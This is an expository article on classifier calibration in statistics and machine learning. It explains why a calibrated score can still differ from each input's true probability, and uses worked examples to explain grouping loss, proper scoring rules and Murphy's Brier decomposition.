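# Calibration on average and at each input: how far a calibrated classifier can be from the best possible prediction

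## What does calibration promise, and what does it leave open?

A probability forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. In an example from *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), it should rain on roughly 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain. Meteorologists studied calibration decades ago, and it is now a standard check on machine-learning classifiers in fields such as medical diagnosis and fraud detection. Because calibration concerns groups of cases, the right probability for a single case can be far from the forecast given to its whole group.

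### Scores, true probabilities and level sets

A probabilistic classifier takes an input X, for instance a patient's age and test results, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The number is an estimate of the probability that the label Y is positive, where Y = 1 might mean that the patient has cancer and Y = 0 that the patient does not. This output is the score, S, and a particular value of it is s. The target of the estimate is the true probability,

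Q = P(Y = 1 | X),

which is the probability of a positive label given everything in the input. Other names for it are the true posterior, the oracle and the regression function. Nobody observes Q directly. A dataset normally holds one label per input, and a single 0 or 1 reveals little about whether the probability behind it was 0.3 or 0.6.

The word "true" needs a caveat, because Q depends on what the input contains. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability rests on a chosen description of the case. One of the paper's examples is the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave the actress Angelina Jolie. The figure presumably came from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation, and other doctors might have put her in a different category. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class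 Problem* (2010) makes the same objection to the medical habit of speaking of a person's "true" risk, because each person belongs to many groups, each with its own rate. Q is still well defined if the population and the list of facts in X stay fixed, but adding a blood test to that list changes Q.

All inputs that receive the same score form a level set. Torabian and Urner (2024), in *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability*, call these sets cells, since a classifier divides the space of inputs into them. The average of Q over a level set is the calibrated score,

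C = E[Q | S].

C equals P(Y = 1 | S), the frequency of positives among inputs with score S, because the score is a function of the input. Averaging the labels at each input gives Q, and averaging Q over the level set gives the same result as averaging all the labels in the set at once. So labels are enough to estimate C, although they do not reveal Q.

A classifier is calibrated when C = S, that is, when E[Q | S = s] = s for every score s that occurs. The calibration error at s is s − E[Q | S = s], so a positive error means that the scores are too high. For example, if half of the patients with a score of 0.6 have cancer, the error at 0.6 is 0.1.

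### Measuring calibration

The usual way to show calibration is a reliability diagram. An analyst sorts the scores into bins, often ten or fifteen, and plots the fraction of positives in each bin against the bin's average score. For a calibrated classifier, the points fall on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high, and points above it mean they are too low. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that more bins leave fewer cases in each, which makes the fractions noisier, and that sparsely filled bins can mislead.

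The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average size of the calibration error:

ECE = E[ |S − C| ].

The estimate of expected calibration error (ECE) is a weighted sum of the absolute gaps between the average score and the fraction of positives in each bin, where each bin's weight is its share of the cases. Suppose 800 of 1,000 cases fall in a bin with an average score of 0.10 and 12% positives, and the other 200 fall in a bin with an average score of 0.80 and 65% positives. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.046. As the German AI organisation appliedAI points out in an overview of calibration, a classifier can be badly wrong at scores it rarely gives and still have a small ECE, because those scores get little weight.

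Binning also hides errors, since a score that is too high and another that is too low cancel if they land in the same bin. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of score-correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. It ranked the methods by the Brier score, explained below, and kept the binned ECE only as a diagnostic.

Overconfidence is a kind of miscalibration in which scores are too extreme. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) defines an overconfident model as one that gives scores further from 0.5 than the frequencies warrant, and an underconfident model as one that gives scores too close to 0.5. Scores can also be too high overall, which is a different fault, and a model can have both. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for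 obstructive coronary artery disease whose risk estimates were too high overall and also too extreme when it was validated on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck.

Such errors can change how many people are selected for treatment. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that ranked patients almost equally well. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

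### More than two classes

With more than two classes the score is a list of probabilities, and the definition of calibration splits. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, set out three versions:

- Joint calibration: among inputs with the same full list of probabilities, every class occurs as often as the list states.
- Classwise calibration: for each class separately, among inputs that receive the same probability for that class, it occurs that often.
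- Top-label calibration: among inputs with the same highest probability, the predicted class is correct that often.

Joint calibration implies both classwise and top-label calibration, but neither implies joint calibration. Top-label calibration is the most common notion in machine learning because it needs the least data to check. For top-label calibration, the ECE compares the highest predicted probability with the accuracy of the prediction. This notion doesn't constrain how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. For example, a car's camera system might assign 60% to "frog" and 40% to "cat". If the system is top-label calibrated, "frog" is right 60% of the time when the confidence is 60%, but the other 40% could all be humans. With two classes, joint and classwise calibration coincide, and the definitions above apply unchanged.

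### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a loss for probability forecasts whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. The two best known are the Brier score, (S − Y)², and the log-loss, which is −log S when the label is positive and −log(1 − S) when it is negative.

For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why this works. If an input has true probability q and the forecast is p, the expected loss is

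q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first vanishes only at p = q. With q = 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21 and a forecast of 0.9 one of 0.25. The log-loss behaves in the same way: the expected losses are about 0.61 and 0.76. (Perez-Lebel and colleagues add up the Brier score over both classes, which doubles its values.)

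A proper scoring rule therefore ranks forecasters using labels alone, but the ranking does not show how close the winner is to Q. In an example from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, a classifier has a Brier score of 0.15. Its forecasts could be the best possible for a noisy problem, or poor ones for a problem in which the input nearly determines the label. A proper scoring rule also does not measure calibration alone. A forecast of 0.5 for every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, although *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a score of 0 as perfect calibration and a score of 1 as the worst possible.

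### Right on average, wrong for each input

Two statements about a classifier look alike and differ greatly in strength:

E[Y | S = s] = s for every score s,

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = s(x) for every input x,

where s(x) is the score of input x. The first is calibration. The second means that the score equals the true probability everywhere, and it implies the first, because if every input in a level set has true probability s then so does their average. The reverse fails, and the simplest counterexample is a forecast that never changes.

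Suppose 30% of the patients at a clinic have a disease, and a classifier gives every patient a score of 0.3. The only level set is the whole clinic, and 30% of it is positive, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Its ECE is zero and its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal, even though it uses no information about individual patients. Torabian and Urner give a more extreme example with two equally common kinds of input, one always positive and the other always negative. A constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated, but it differs from the true probability by 0.5 on every input, and applying any threshold to it gives a yes-or-no classifier that is wrong half the time.

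Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, observes that the true probability is also calibrated. The best possible forecast and the constant forecast, which ignores the input, therefore pass the same test. The constant forecast has zero sharpness, which Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, define as the variance of the calibrated score across inputs. They also explain that the real aim is a score close to P(Y = 1 | X), but that this is hard to estimate when X has many dimensions, so people settle for calibration, a weaker condition that captures some of the same intuition.

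A classifier whose scores vary can have the same problem among inputs that get the same score. In an example from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, a calibrated classifier gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer. But everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, while only 20% of the other half does. The average is still 0.6, and the score is off by 0.4 from the actual rate in each half.

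A classifier can be calibrated and as accurate as possible but still give the wrong probability for every input. Suppose two equally large groups have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and everyone in both gets a score of 0.7. The scores are calibrated because the average true probability is 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, they also give the same yes-or-no predictions as the true probabilities would, so accuracy is the best possible. Torabian and Urner prove that such a classifier exists whenever the true probability takes at least two different values on the same side of 0.5, which covers almost any realistic problem.

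Calibration is still useful. According to the appliedAI overview, a calibrated score is the best possible forecast for someone who knows only the score about the input. Höltgen says that calibration gives the number of events that will occur without identifying which ones. That number is enough for a gambler who places the same bet many times, but a patient deciding on surgery would rather know what will happen in their own case.

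Medical statisticians have separate names for the two conditions. In the hierarchy that Van Calster and colleagues describe, "moderate" calibration means that among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 have the event. "Strong" calibration requires the same for every combination of predictor values, and they call it utopian. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) gives some evidence of the gap between the two. It reports on 59,400 models trained to diagnose ovarian cancer and applied to the same 100 patients. Even among models that performed well for the population, estimates for the same person varied considerably, so these models cannot all be close to one true probability per patient. But the study deliberately varied the populations and measurement procedures as well as the modelling choices, and some of the disagreement comes from those differences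 in population and measurement. The disagreement also does not show how far any one model was from Q.

### How authors confuse the two

Perez-Lebel and colleagues collected four published statements that blur the distinction between calibration on average and at each input. Kuhn and Johnson write in their textbook *Applied Predictive Modeling* that, for good calibration, "the probabilities must effectively reflect the true likelihood of the event of interest". Gupta and colleagues, in a 2020 paper, define calibrated values as those that "match the true probabilities of correct class assignments". Garcin and Stéphan, writing on credit scoring in 2021, describe calibration as a way to map predicted probabilities to the true ones. Flach defines calibration correctly in a 2016 encyclopedia article, but then concludes that the classifier "approximates, in some sense, the class posterior".

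The four examples are not equally bad. Flach hedges, and a generous reader could take Gupta and colleagues to mean the probability of being correct given the score, which would be right. The examples are hand-picked, mostly from well-regarded works, so they show that the confusion occurs in respected texts but not how often it occurs.

Some papers still describe calibration as if it meant matching the true posterior. McDowell and colleagues, for example, write the correct formula for calibration but explain it as the prediction for a sample being "the same as the true posterior". More often, the problem is ambiguous terminology. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) uses "true probability" for E[y | p], the frequency given the prediction, which is C in the notation used here. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026)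 uses "true conditional outcome probabilities" where the condition is the score alone. Both formulas are correct, but a reader who skips them could easily take the words to mean Q. Even "strong calibration" has two meanings. Van Calster and colleagues use it for the condition S = Q, while the appliedAI overview uses it for joint calibration, which a constant forecast can satisfy.

### The spread within a level set

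The usual remedy for a miscalibrated classifier is recalibration, which fits a function on held-out labelled cases and applies it to the classifier's scores so that they match observed frequencies. As Berta and colleagues note, the easiest such function replaces every score with the base rate, which roughly calibrates any classifier but leaves it unable to tell cases apart.

Calibration fixes the average of Q within each level set and leaves open how widely Q varies around that average. The measure of this variation is the conditional spread,

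V_Q(s) = Var(Q | S = s),

or V_B(s) = Var(B | S = s) when the ideal is B, the best prediction that a finite training set allows. In the cancer example, where half the group has a true probability of 1 and the other half 0.2, V_Q(0.6) is 0.16, a standard deviation of 0.4.

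## How far can the true probability stray when a classifier is calibrated?

Calibration limits the conditional spread but does not determine it. A true probability cannot exceed 1, so if the true probabilities for inputs scored 0.95 average 0.95, few of them can be very low. The exact limit follows from an identity that splits the variance of the labels into two parts.

### Label noise and spread

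Suppose we pick an input at random from the level set of s and code its label as 1 if positive and 0 otherwise. The label is positive with probability C, so its variance is C(1 − C). Part of that variance comes from the choice of input, because some inputs in the level set may have higher true probabilities than others. The rest is label noise, since even a particular input's label is random. That label is positive with probability Q, so its variance is Q(1 − Q).

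The average label noise in the level set is

E[Q(1 − Q) | S = s] = E[Q | S = s] − E[Q² | S = s].

E[Q | S = s] is C by definition. The mean of a square equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so E[Q² | S = s] = V_Q(s) + C². The average label noise is therefore C − C² − V_Q(s), which rearranges to

C(1 − C) = E[Q(1 − Q) | S = s] + V_Q(s).

For a calibrated classifier, C = s, so label noise and spread add up to s(1 − s). Calibration determines this total but not how much of it is noise and how much is spread.

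In the cancer example, where half the people with a score of 0.6 have a true risk of 1.0 and the other half 0.2, the spread is 0.16. There is no label noise in the group that is certain to have cancer. In the other group it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the average is 0.08. The total is 0.24, which is 0.6 × 0.4. Two other populations could lie behind the same score:

| True risks of the people with a score of 0.6 | Label noise | Spread | Total |
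|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for everyone | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 for half, 0.2 for half | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In all three populations 60% of the people have cancer, and a list of scores and outcomes would look the same. The score is exactly right for everyone in the population where all the risks are 0.6, but it is off by at least 0.4 for everyone in the other two. Telling the populations apart takes more information, such as the patients' other features or several labels per input.

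### The largest possible spread

Label noise cannot be negative, so the identity gives an upper limit for any calibrated score:

V_Q(s) ≤ s(1 − s).

The spread reaches this limit only when every true probability in the level set is 0 or 1, meaning the input determines the label. At s = 0.75 the limit is 0.1875, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.43.

The limit is lower for a classifier that is also as accurate as possible at a threshold of 0.5. Such a classifier never puts its score on the wrong side of the threshold, so behind a score above 1/2 every Q lies between 1/2 and 1. The product (1 − Q)(Q − 1/2) is then never negative, and neither is its average over the level set:

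0 ≤ E[(1 − Q)(Q − 1/2) | S = s] = (3/2)s − 1/2 − E[Q² | S = s].

Replacing E[Q² | S = s] with V_Q(s) + s² gives

V_Q(s) ≤ (3/2)s − 1/2 − s² = (1 − s)(s − 1/2).

The spread reaches this limit when every Q is either 1/2 or 1. For scores below 1/2, the same argument gives a limit of s(1/2 − s). At s = 0.75 the limit is 0.0625, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.25. The spread reaches it when equal numbers of inputs have true probabilities of 1/2 and 1.

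| Score | Largest spread if calibrated | Standard deviation | Largest spread if also optimally accurate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.43 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 0.0049 | 0.07 |

Optimal accuracy makes the most difference near a score of 0.5. If the true probabilities average 0.5 and no two are on opposite sides of 0.5, they must all equal 0.5. The spread of 0.16 in the cancer example exceeds the 0.04 that optimal accuracy allows at a score of 0.6, so that classifier cannot be optimally accurate. It predicts cancer for everyone in the level set and is right 60% of the time. Someone who knew the true risks would predict cancer only for the high-risk half and be right 90% of the time.

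Even when the standard deviation is small, the true probability can be far from the score for some inputs. Among inputs with a calibrated score of 0.99, for example, one in a hundred could have a true probability of 0. Calibration limits the share of such inputs. The average of 1 − Q over the level set is 1 − s, and 1 − Q is at least 1 − t for every input with Q at or below t. The share of such inputs is therefore at most (1 − s)/(1 − t). At most 2% of inputs with a score of 0.99 can have a true probability of 0.5 or less, compared with 60% of inputs with a score of 0.7.

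### Calibrated and optimally accurate, but wrong almost everywhere

Perez-Lebel and colleagues illustrate the optimally accurate case with a classifier that gives only two scores, 0.2 and 0.7. They write that the variance of Q at each score can be arbitrarily large as long as Q and S stay on the same side of the threshold. By the limit above, that condition keeps the variance to at most 0.0625 at any score.

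They also give a general way to construct examples. Let the input be a single number x, distributed symmetrically around zero (as in the standard normal), and let the score s depend only on |x|. The inputs x and −x then share a score and are equally likely. Set the true probability to s + Δ at x and s − Δ at −x. These average to s, so the classifier is calibrated for any Δ. If Δ is small enough to keep both probabilities on the same side of 0.5 as s, the accuracy is also optimal.

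The spread in this recipe is Δ². At a score of 0.75, Δ can be as large as 0.25, which gives the maximum spread of 0.0625. At a score of 0.9, Δ can be at most 0.1, because s + Δ cannot exceed 1, so the spread is at most 0.01. The limit at this score is 0.04, but reaching it requires groups of unequal size, with 80% of the inputs at a true probability of 1 and 20% at 0.5. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that changing the weights of the two groups allows such cases.

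Perez-Lebel and colleagues concede that a classifier that ignores the sign of its only input is unusual, and they offer a more realistic example, modelled on the last layer of a neural network. The score is a sigmoid (an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1) of a weighted sum of the features, so it stays the same when the input moves in a direction that doesn't change the sum. Along such a direction, they let the true probability rise above the score on one side and fall below it by the same amount on the other. With normally distributed inputs, these deviations cancel at every score. The calibration curve, which they drew from a million simulated samples, looks like that of a perfect classifier, although the scores differ from the true probabilities almost everywhere.

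Such constructions are not evidence that trained networks actually have a large spread, which is an empirical matter.

### Splitting a proper score into three losses

The spread also has a price in any proper scoring rule. Let L(p, q) be the expected loss of a forecast p for an input with true probability q. The lowest expected loss is L(q, q), which statisticians call the entropy e(q). The excess over it is the divergence,

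d(p, q) = L(p, q) − e(q),

and for a proper scoring rule it is never negative. For the Brier score, e(q) = q(1 − q) and d(p, q) = (p − q)². For the log-loss, e(q) is the Shannon entropy and d(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

By these definitions, the expected loss at a single input is d(S, Q) + e(Q). Averaging over all inputs gives

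E[loss] = E[d(S, Q)] + E[e(Q)].

The next step is to divide d(S, Q) into the distance from the score to the calibrated score and the distance from the calibrated score to the true probability. Since e(Q) cancels,

d(S, Q) − d(C, Q) = L(S, Q) − L(C, Q).

Within a level set S and C are constants. L is also linear in its second argument, because the expected loss is Q times the loss for a positive label plus 1 − Q times the loss for a negative one. Averaging the right-hand side over the level set therefore just replaces Q with its mean, C, and gives L(S, C) − L(C, C), which is d(S, C). It follows that

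E[loss] = E[d(S, C)] + E[d(C, Q)] + E[e(Q)].

The three terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss, in that order. For the two usual scoring rules they are:

- Brier score: E[(S − C)²] + E[V_Q(S)] + E[Q(1 − Q)]
- Log-loss: E[KL(C‖S)] + E[KL(Q‖C)] + H(Y | X)

The grouping loss for the Brier score is the average conditional spread. For the log-loss, it is the average KL divergence between the true probability and the calibrated score. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that this average KL divergence equals the conditional mutual information I(Y; X | S), which measures how much information the full input adds about the label once the score is known. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the full input is known.

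The calibration loss is zero for the people with a score of 0.6 in the cancer example. Their Brier score of 0.24 is the sum of a grouping loss of 0.16 and an irreducible loss of 0.08. Their log-loss of 0.67 is the sum of a grouping loss of 0.42 and an irreducible loss of 0.25.

The same spread can produce different grouping losses in log-loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example in which two equally common inputs have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and both get a score of 0.5. The spread is 0.16, as in the cancer example, but the grouping loss in log-loss is 0.37 instead of 0.42. However, this loss, I(Y; X | S), does limit the spread. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the KL divergence between the true probability and the score is at least twice their squared difference, so the average spread is at most half of I(Y; X | S).

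Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the grouping loss is a generalised variance for any proper scoring rule. At each score it equals the entropy e(C) minus the average of e(Q), which is how much the entropy would fall on average if the forecaster could see the whole input. With the Brier score this is C(1 − C) minus the average label noise, which is the variance identity again. The decomposition also applies to top-label calibration, where the label is whether the predicted class is correct and Q is the probability that it is, given the input.

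### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Weather forecasters had been splitting the Brier score into three parts long before anyone spoke of grouping loss. The version they still use comes from the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who published it in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the calibration loss, E[(S − C)²], so lower is better. Resolution is the variance of C, which Sun and colleagues call sharpness. Uncertainty is the variance of the labels, c(1 − c), where c is the base rate, the share of positives in the whole population. This variance does not depend on the forecaster.

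Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* shows that each part is a Brier score or a difference between two of them. Reliability is the Brier score of the original scores minus that of the calibrated scores. Resolution is the Brier score of a constant forecast of the base rate minus that of the calibrated scores, and uncertainty is the Brier score of that constant forecast. The grouping loss can be written the same way, as the Brier score of the calibrated scores minus that of the true probabilities.

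A small dataset from Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, makes the comparison concrete. It has eight cases, five of them positive. A model gives a score of 0.9 to four cases, of which three are positive, and a score of 0.3 to the other four, of which two are positive. Behind the score of 0.9 are two cases with a true probability of 1 and two with 0.5. Behind the score of 0.3 all four have a true probability of 0.5. (Kull and Flach add up the Brier score over both classes, so their values are twice those given here.)

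| Forecast | Four cases with a score of 0.9 | Four cases with a score of 0.3 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.2344 |
| Model's scores | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2500 |
| Calibrated scores | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.2188 |
| True probabilities | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |

The calibration loss and the grouping loss are both about 0.031, and the irreducible loss is 0.1875. In Murphy's terms, reliability is 0.031, resolution 0.016 and uncertainty 0.234. Among inputs with a calibrated score of 0.75, the true probability has a variance of 0.0625, the most that optimal accuracy permits.

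Kull and Flach also consider a model that gives 0.4 in place of 0.3. Its Brier score is better, at 0.235, but it sorts the cases into the same two level sets. The grouping loss and the irreducible loss therefore stay the same, and the whole improvement comes from a lower calibration loss. Grouping loss depends only on which inputs share a score, so recalibration that keeps the level sets intact cannot reduce it.

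The two ways of splitting the score are related through the variance of the true probability. By the law of total variance,

Var(Q) = Var(C) + E[V_Q(S)].

Var(Q) is the resolution of a forecaster who knows every true probability, so for the Brier score the grouping loss is the resolution that the classifier misses. In the dataset of eight cases, Var(Q) is 0.047, and the model achieves a third of it. Murphy's formula compares the classifier with the base rate, so it can be calculated from scores and labels alone. Calculating the grouping loss requires Q, or at least an estimate of it, because the loss is measured against the best possible forecast.

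### How the idea developed

Murphy published a two-part split of the Brier score in 1972, and according to Kull and Flach he reused the word "resolution" in 1973 for a different quantity. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, extended the two-part version to every scoring rule that is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability gives the best expected score. The two parts measure calibration and what they call refinement, which in the notation used here corresponds to E[e(C)], the loss left after perfect recalibration.

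DeGroot and Fienberg compare well-calibrated weather forecasters. They call forecaster A at least as refined as forecaster B if adding randomness to A's forecasts could produce forecasts like B's without losing calibration. The least refined forecaster announces the base rate every day, and the most refined always says 0 or 1 and is always right. Many pairs of forecasters cannot be ranked this way, which is one reason to use a scoring rule, since it ranks them all.

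Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use the same split to argue that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than the calibration score. A forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small, but the Brier score also includes refinement. Refinement loss is the sum of grouping loss and irreducible loss. Comparing two forecasters' Brier scores is fair if they predict the same events from the same inputs, because their irreducible loss is then the same. The comparison is not fair across different problems, because the irreducible loss can differ.

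Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended Murphy's three-part decomposition to all strictly proper scoring rules and any finite number of outcomes. He also derived a formula for the resolution a less informed forecast loses relative to a better informed one. If the better informed forecast is Q and the other is S, the lost resolution is E[d(C, Q)], which is the grouping loss, although Bröcker did not single out this case or name it.

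Bröcker warns that when forecasts are miscalibrated, a proper scoring rule may give a better total score to the less informative one. In Kull and Flach's dataset, for example, the base rate has a better Brier score than the model, even though the model's scores carry some information about the labels and the base rate carries none.

The name "grouping loss" comes from a 2014 paper by Kull and Flach. In 2015, they observed that no existing decomposition involved the loss of the optimal model, and they proved that the loss splits into calibration, grouping and irreducible loss for any strictly proper scoring rule. For the Brier score and the log-loss, they also separated out the part of the calibration loss that is due to the average score differing from the base rate.

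Tasche's *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) describes the grouping loss as a gap between the information available in the features and the information that the calibrated score uses, and suggests "information gap loss" as an alternative name. The paper's terms differ from Kull and Flach's. It uses "refinement loss" for E[Q(1 − Q)], which Kull and Flach call irreducible, and "calibration loss" for E[(S − Q)²], which includes the grouping loss, so a perfectly calibrated classifier can have a large calibration loss.

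Charpentier and Fernandes Machado combine these results into one rule that holds for any nested sets of information, such as the score and the full input. Adding unobserved causes of the label as a further level turns part of the loss previously treated as irreducible into another grouping term.

### When the grouping loss is zero

For a strictly proper scoring rule, the grouping loss is zero only if C = Q for almost every input. Inputs that share a score must then share a true probability. Statisticians call such a score sufficient for the label, because someone who knows the score learns nothing more about the label from the rest of the input. Two patients with unrelated symptoms can still share a score without any loss if their true risks are equal.

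Neither sufficiency nor calibration implies the other. A classifier that always outputs half the true probability is badly miscalibrated, but its grouping loss is zero, and doubling every score would recover the true probabilities. A constant forecast of the base rate has no calibration loss but has the largest possible grouping loss, which is Var(Q) for the Brier score.

Bröcker explains sufficiency through imitation. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can imitate any classifier that uses the same input. For each input, the forecaster draws a score at random from the distribution of scores that the classifier gives to inputs with the same true probability. The imitation and the classifier then have the same joint distribution of scores and labels, so their expected scores are equal under any scoring rule. A forecaster who knows only the classifier's scores can imitate the true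 probabilities only if the grouping loss is zero.

A score is also sufficient if it puts all inputs in the same order as their true probabilities and gives tied scores only to inputs with equal true probabilities. The condition on ties is essential because a constant score never puts two inputs in the wrong order, yet carries no information. Tasche identifies a related condition as a useful criterion: comonotonicity, which roughly means that the score and the true probability rise and fall together.

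### What the average spread hides

For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the average of V_Q(s) over all scores, weighted by how often each score occurs, so a large spread at a rare score barely affects it. Suppose a screening programme gives 950 of 1,000 people a score of 0.02, which is exactly right for each of them. The other 50 get a score of 0.6, but as in the cancer example, half of them have a true risk of 1.0 and half 0.2. The grouping loss is 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008, about the same as for a classifier with middling scores that are all off by 0.09. In the screening programme, however, the error is zero for most people and 0.4 for everyone who scored 0.6, and they are the people most likely to face a decision about treatment.

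The average also changes with the mix of patients. If a hospital used the same classifier and half of its patients scored 0.6, with the same kind of people behind each score as before, V_Q(0.6) would still be 0.16, but the grouping loss would be 0.08, ten times as high. Kull and Flach (2014) worked with the spread at each score, in what they called reliability maps, and used these maps to improve probability estimates for problems with several classes.

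Even V_Q(s) does not describe the whole distribution of true probabilities at a score. A spread of 0.16 at a score of 0.6 could also mean that nobody is certain to have cancer: about 31% of the people have no risk and could safely go home, and the other 69% have a risk of 0.87.

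## Which ideal prediction should the spread be measured against?

The conditional spread measures the variance of an ideal prediction, so its value depends on which ideal is chosen. The cancer example used the true probability Q, which gave a spread of 0.16 among the patients with a score of 0.6. Other ideals can give a spread anywhere from 0 to 0.24 for the same patients, with the same scores and diagnoses. The choice also determines whether a large spread points to a poor classifier or to a lack of data.

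### What the training data allow

Q is a demanding ideal, because a finite training set rarely reveals it. The Bayes-optimal prediction B is the best anyone could do with the training set D. It averages over all the ways in which the true probability could depend on the input, weighting each by its plausibility given a prior and the data:

B = E[Q | D, X].

In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022), Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues write this out for a model in which Q depends on an unknown list of weights w. B is then the average of P(Y = 1 | x, w) over the posterior distribution P(w | D), the probability of each list of weights given the data D.

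The two ideals are linked by the law of total variance. A classifier computes its score from the training data and the input, so anyone who knows D and X also knows S. Within a level set, the variance of Q is therefore the variance of its mean given D and X, plus the average variance that remains around that mean. The mean is B, so

V_Q(s) = V_B(s) + E[Var(Q | D, X) | S = s].

The last term is the average posterior variance of Q at that score. It cannot be negative, so V_B(s) is never larger than V_Q(s). The averages are taken over possible training sets and weights as well as inputs, so the two sides can differ somewhat for one particular training set.

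Suppose the training set in the cancer example is too small to show which patients with a score of 0.6 have a true risk of 1.0 and which have 0.2. For half of these patients, the data make the high risk three times as likely as the low one, so B = 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. For the other half, the odds are reversed, so B = 0.4. The spread of B around 0.6 is 0.04. The posterior variance is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.12 for every patient, and the two terms add up to V_Q(0.6) = 0.16.

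For a calibrated classifier, the average of V_B is the amount by which the Brier score would fall if B replaced the classifier's score. In the example, the Brier score would fall from 0.24 to 0.20 without any new patient records. Knowing the true risks would lower it to 0.08, but that takes more data.

The posterior variance is the expected squared error of B as an estimate of Q. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) derives variance in this way, as the loss that someone expects from the best available action, and defines reducible uncertainty by how new data would change that expected loss. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) separates uncertainty that a larger sample would remove from uncertainty that only richer data would remove. For example, if a clinic's records include nobody under 30, more records from that clinic may reveal little about a patient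 of 25.

*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) proposes V_B as a measure of uncertainty beyond calibration, because B is the best prediction that a finite dataset allows. The calibration error is the same against B as against Q, because averaging either one over a level set gives the same result. In their earlier paper, Clarté and colleagues prove this equality for logistic regression in a solvable model, and find that Q has a much larger variance than B at a given score. So when a classifier looks bad measured against Q, much of the reason is a lack of data.

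*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) measures the spread against Q instead. It calls the whole spread epistemic uncertainty, meaning it comes from the predictor's imperfect knowledge rather than chance in the outcome. Both choices are reasonable for different purposes. An engineer deciding whether to try another training method needs V_B. A patient with a score of 0.6 has more reason to care about V_Q, since an error of 0.4 is just as large whether the algorithm or the dataset caused it.

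B also has drawbacks. It depends on the prior, and computing it requires knowing how the data arose, which analysts know in a simulation but rarely in a hospital. In the second paper by Clarté and colleagues, B is the best prediction from the outputs of a network's fixed first layer, so it leaves out any improvement from a better first layer. Other papers use the best model within a chosen class as the ideal. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, points out that such a model's remaining error is irreducible only for someone committed to that class.

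### When the input fixes the label

The input fully determines some labels. The statement "4,817 + 2,965 = 7,782" is either correct or not, and a clear photograph either shows a cat or doesn't. Q is then 0 or 1 for every input, so V_Q(s) equals its upper limit, s(1 − s), at every calibrated score. This value depends only on the score, not on how good the classifier is. The average of V_Q still differs between classifiers, but it equals the Brier score.

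V_B can still be informative. When Q is 0 or 1, its posterior variance is B(1 − B), so

V_B(s) = s(1 − s) − E[B(1 − B) | S = s].

At a given score s, V_B is zero if the training data cannot distinguish the cats from the other animals, and s(1 − s) if the data determine the answer in every case. Sums are harder to fit into this scheme because a prior that includes the rules of addition determines every answer before any data arrive, which makes B equal to Q. The definition of B assumes unlimited computing power, so a calculation that nobody had time to finish counts as information that the classifier failed to use.

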